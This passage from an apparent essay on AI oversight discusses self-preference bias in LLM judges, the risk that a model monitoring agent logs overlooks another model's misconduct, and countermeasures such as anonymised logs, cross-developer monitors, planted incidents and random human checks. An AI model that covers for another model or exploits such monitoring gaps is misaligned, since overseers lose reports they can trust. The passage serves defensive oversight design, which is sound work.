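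*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reached a different result. Ten models judged sets of story requirements instead of written prose, and their preference for their own work disappeared when they did not know whose it was. Labels naming the author brought a bias back, even when the labels were false. The two results may be compatible if judges favour a familiar writing style. The medical study is probably the closer comparison because agents' logs contain a lot of written reasoning. Neither study tested whether a model would overlook another model's misconduct.

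The overseer should remove model names from logs and have models from several developers read them. It could also use the planted errors suggested earlier for human recruits to measure how many incidents each model misses. If a model missed 10 out of 100, its users would know that a clean report doesn't prove there were no incidents. But a model that catches planted incidents might still miss real ones. *AuditBench* found that AI investigators' tools worked much better on some target models than on others, depending on how the targets had been trained.

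Independent models might be less capable than the project's. At the recent rate of progress, a model eight months behind could handle tasks only about a quarter as long. The overseer could use independent models for the main search and the project's model for a second reading, and have its own specialists check every disagreement. The specialists would also need to read some passages chosen at random, in case both models missed the same incident.
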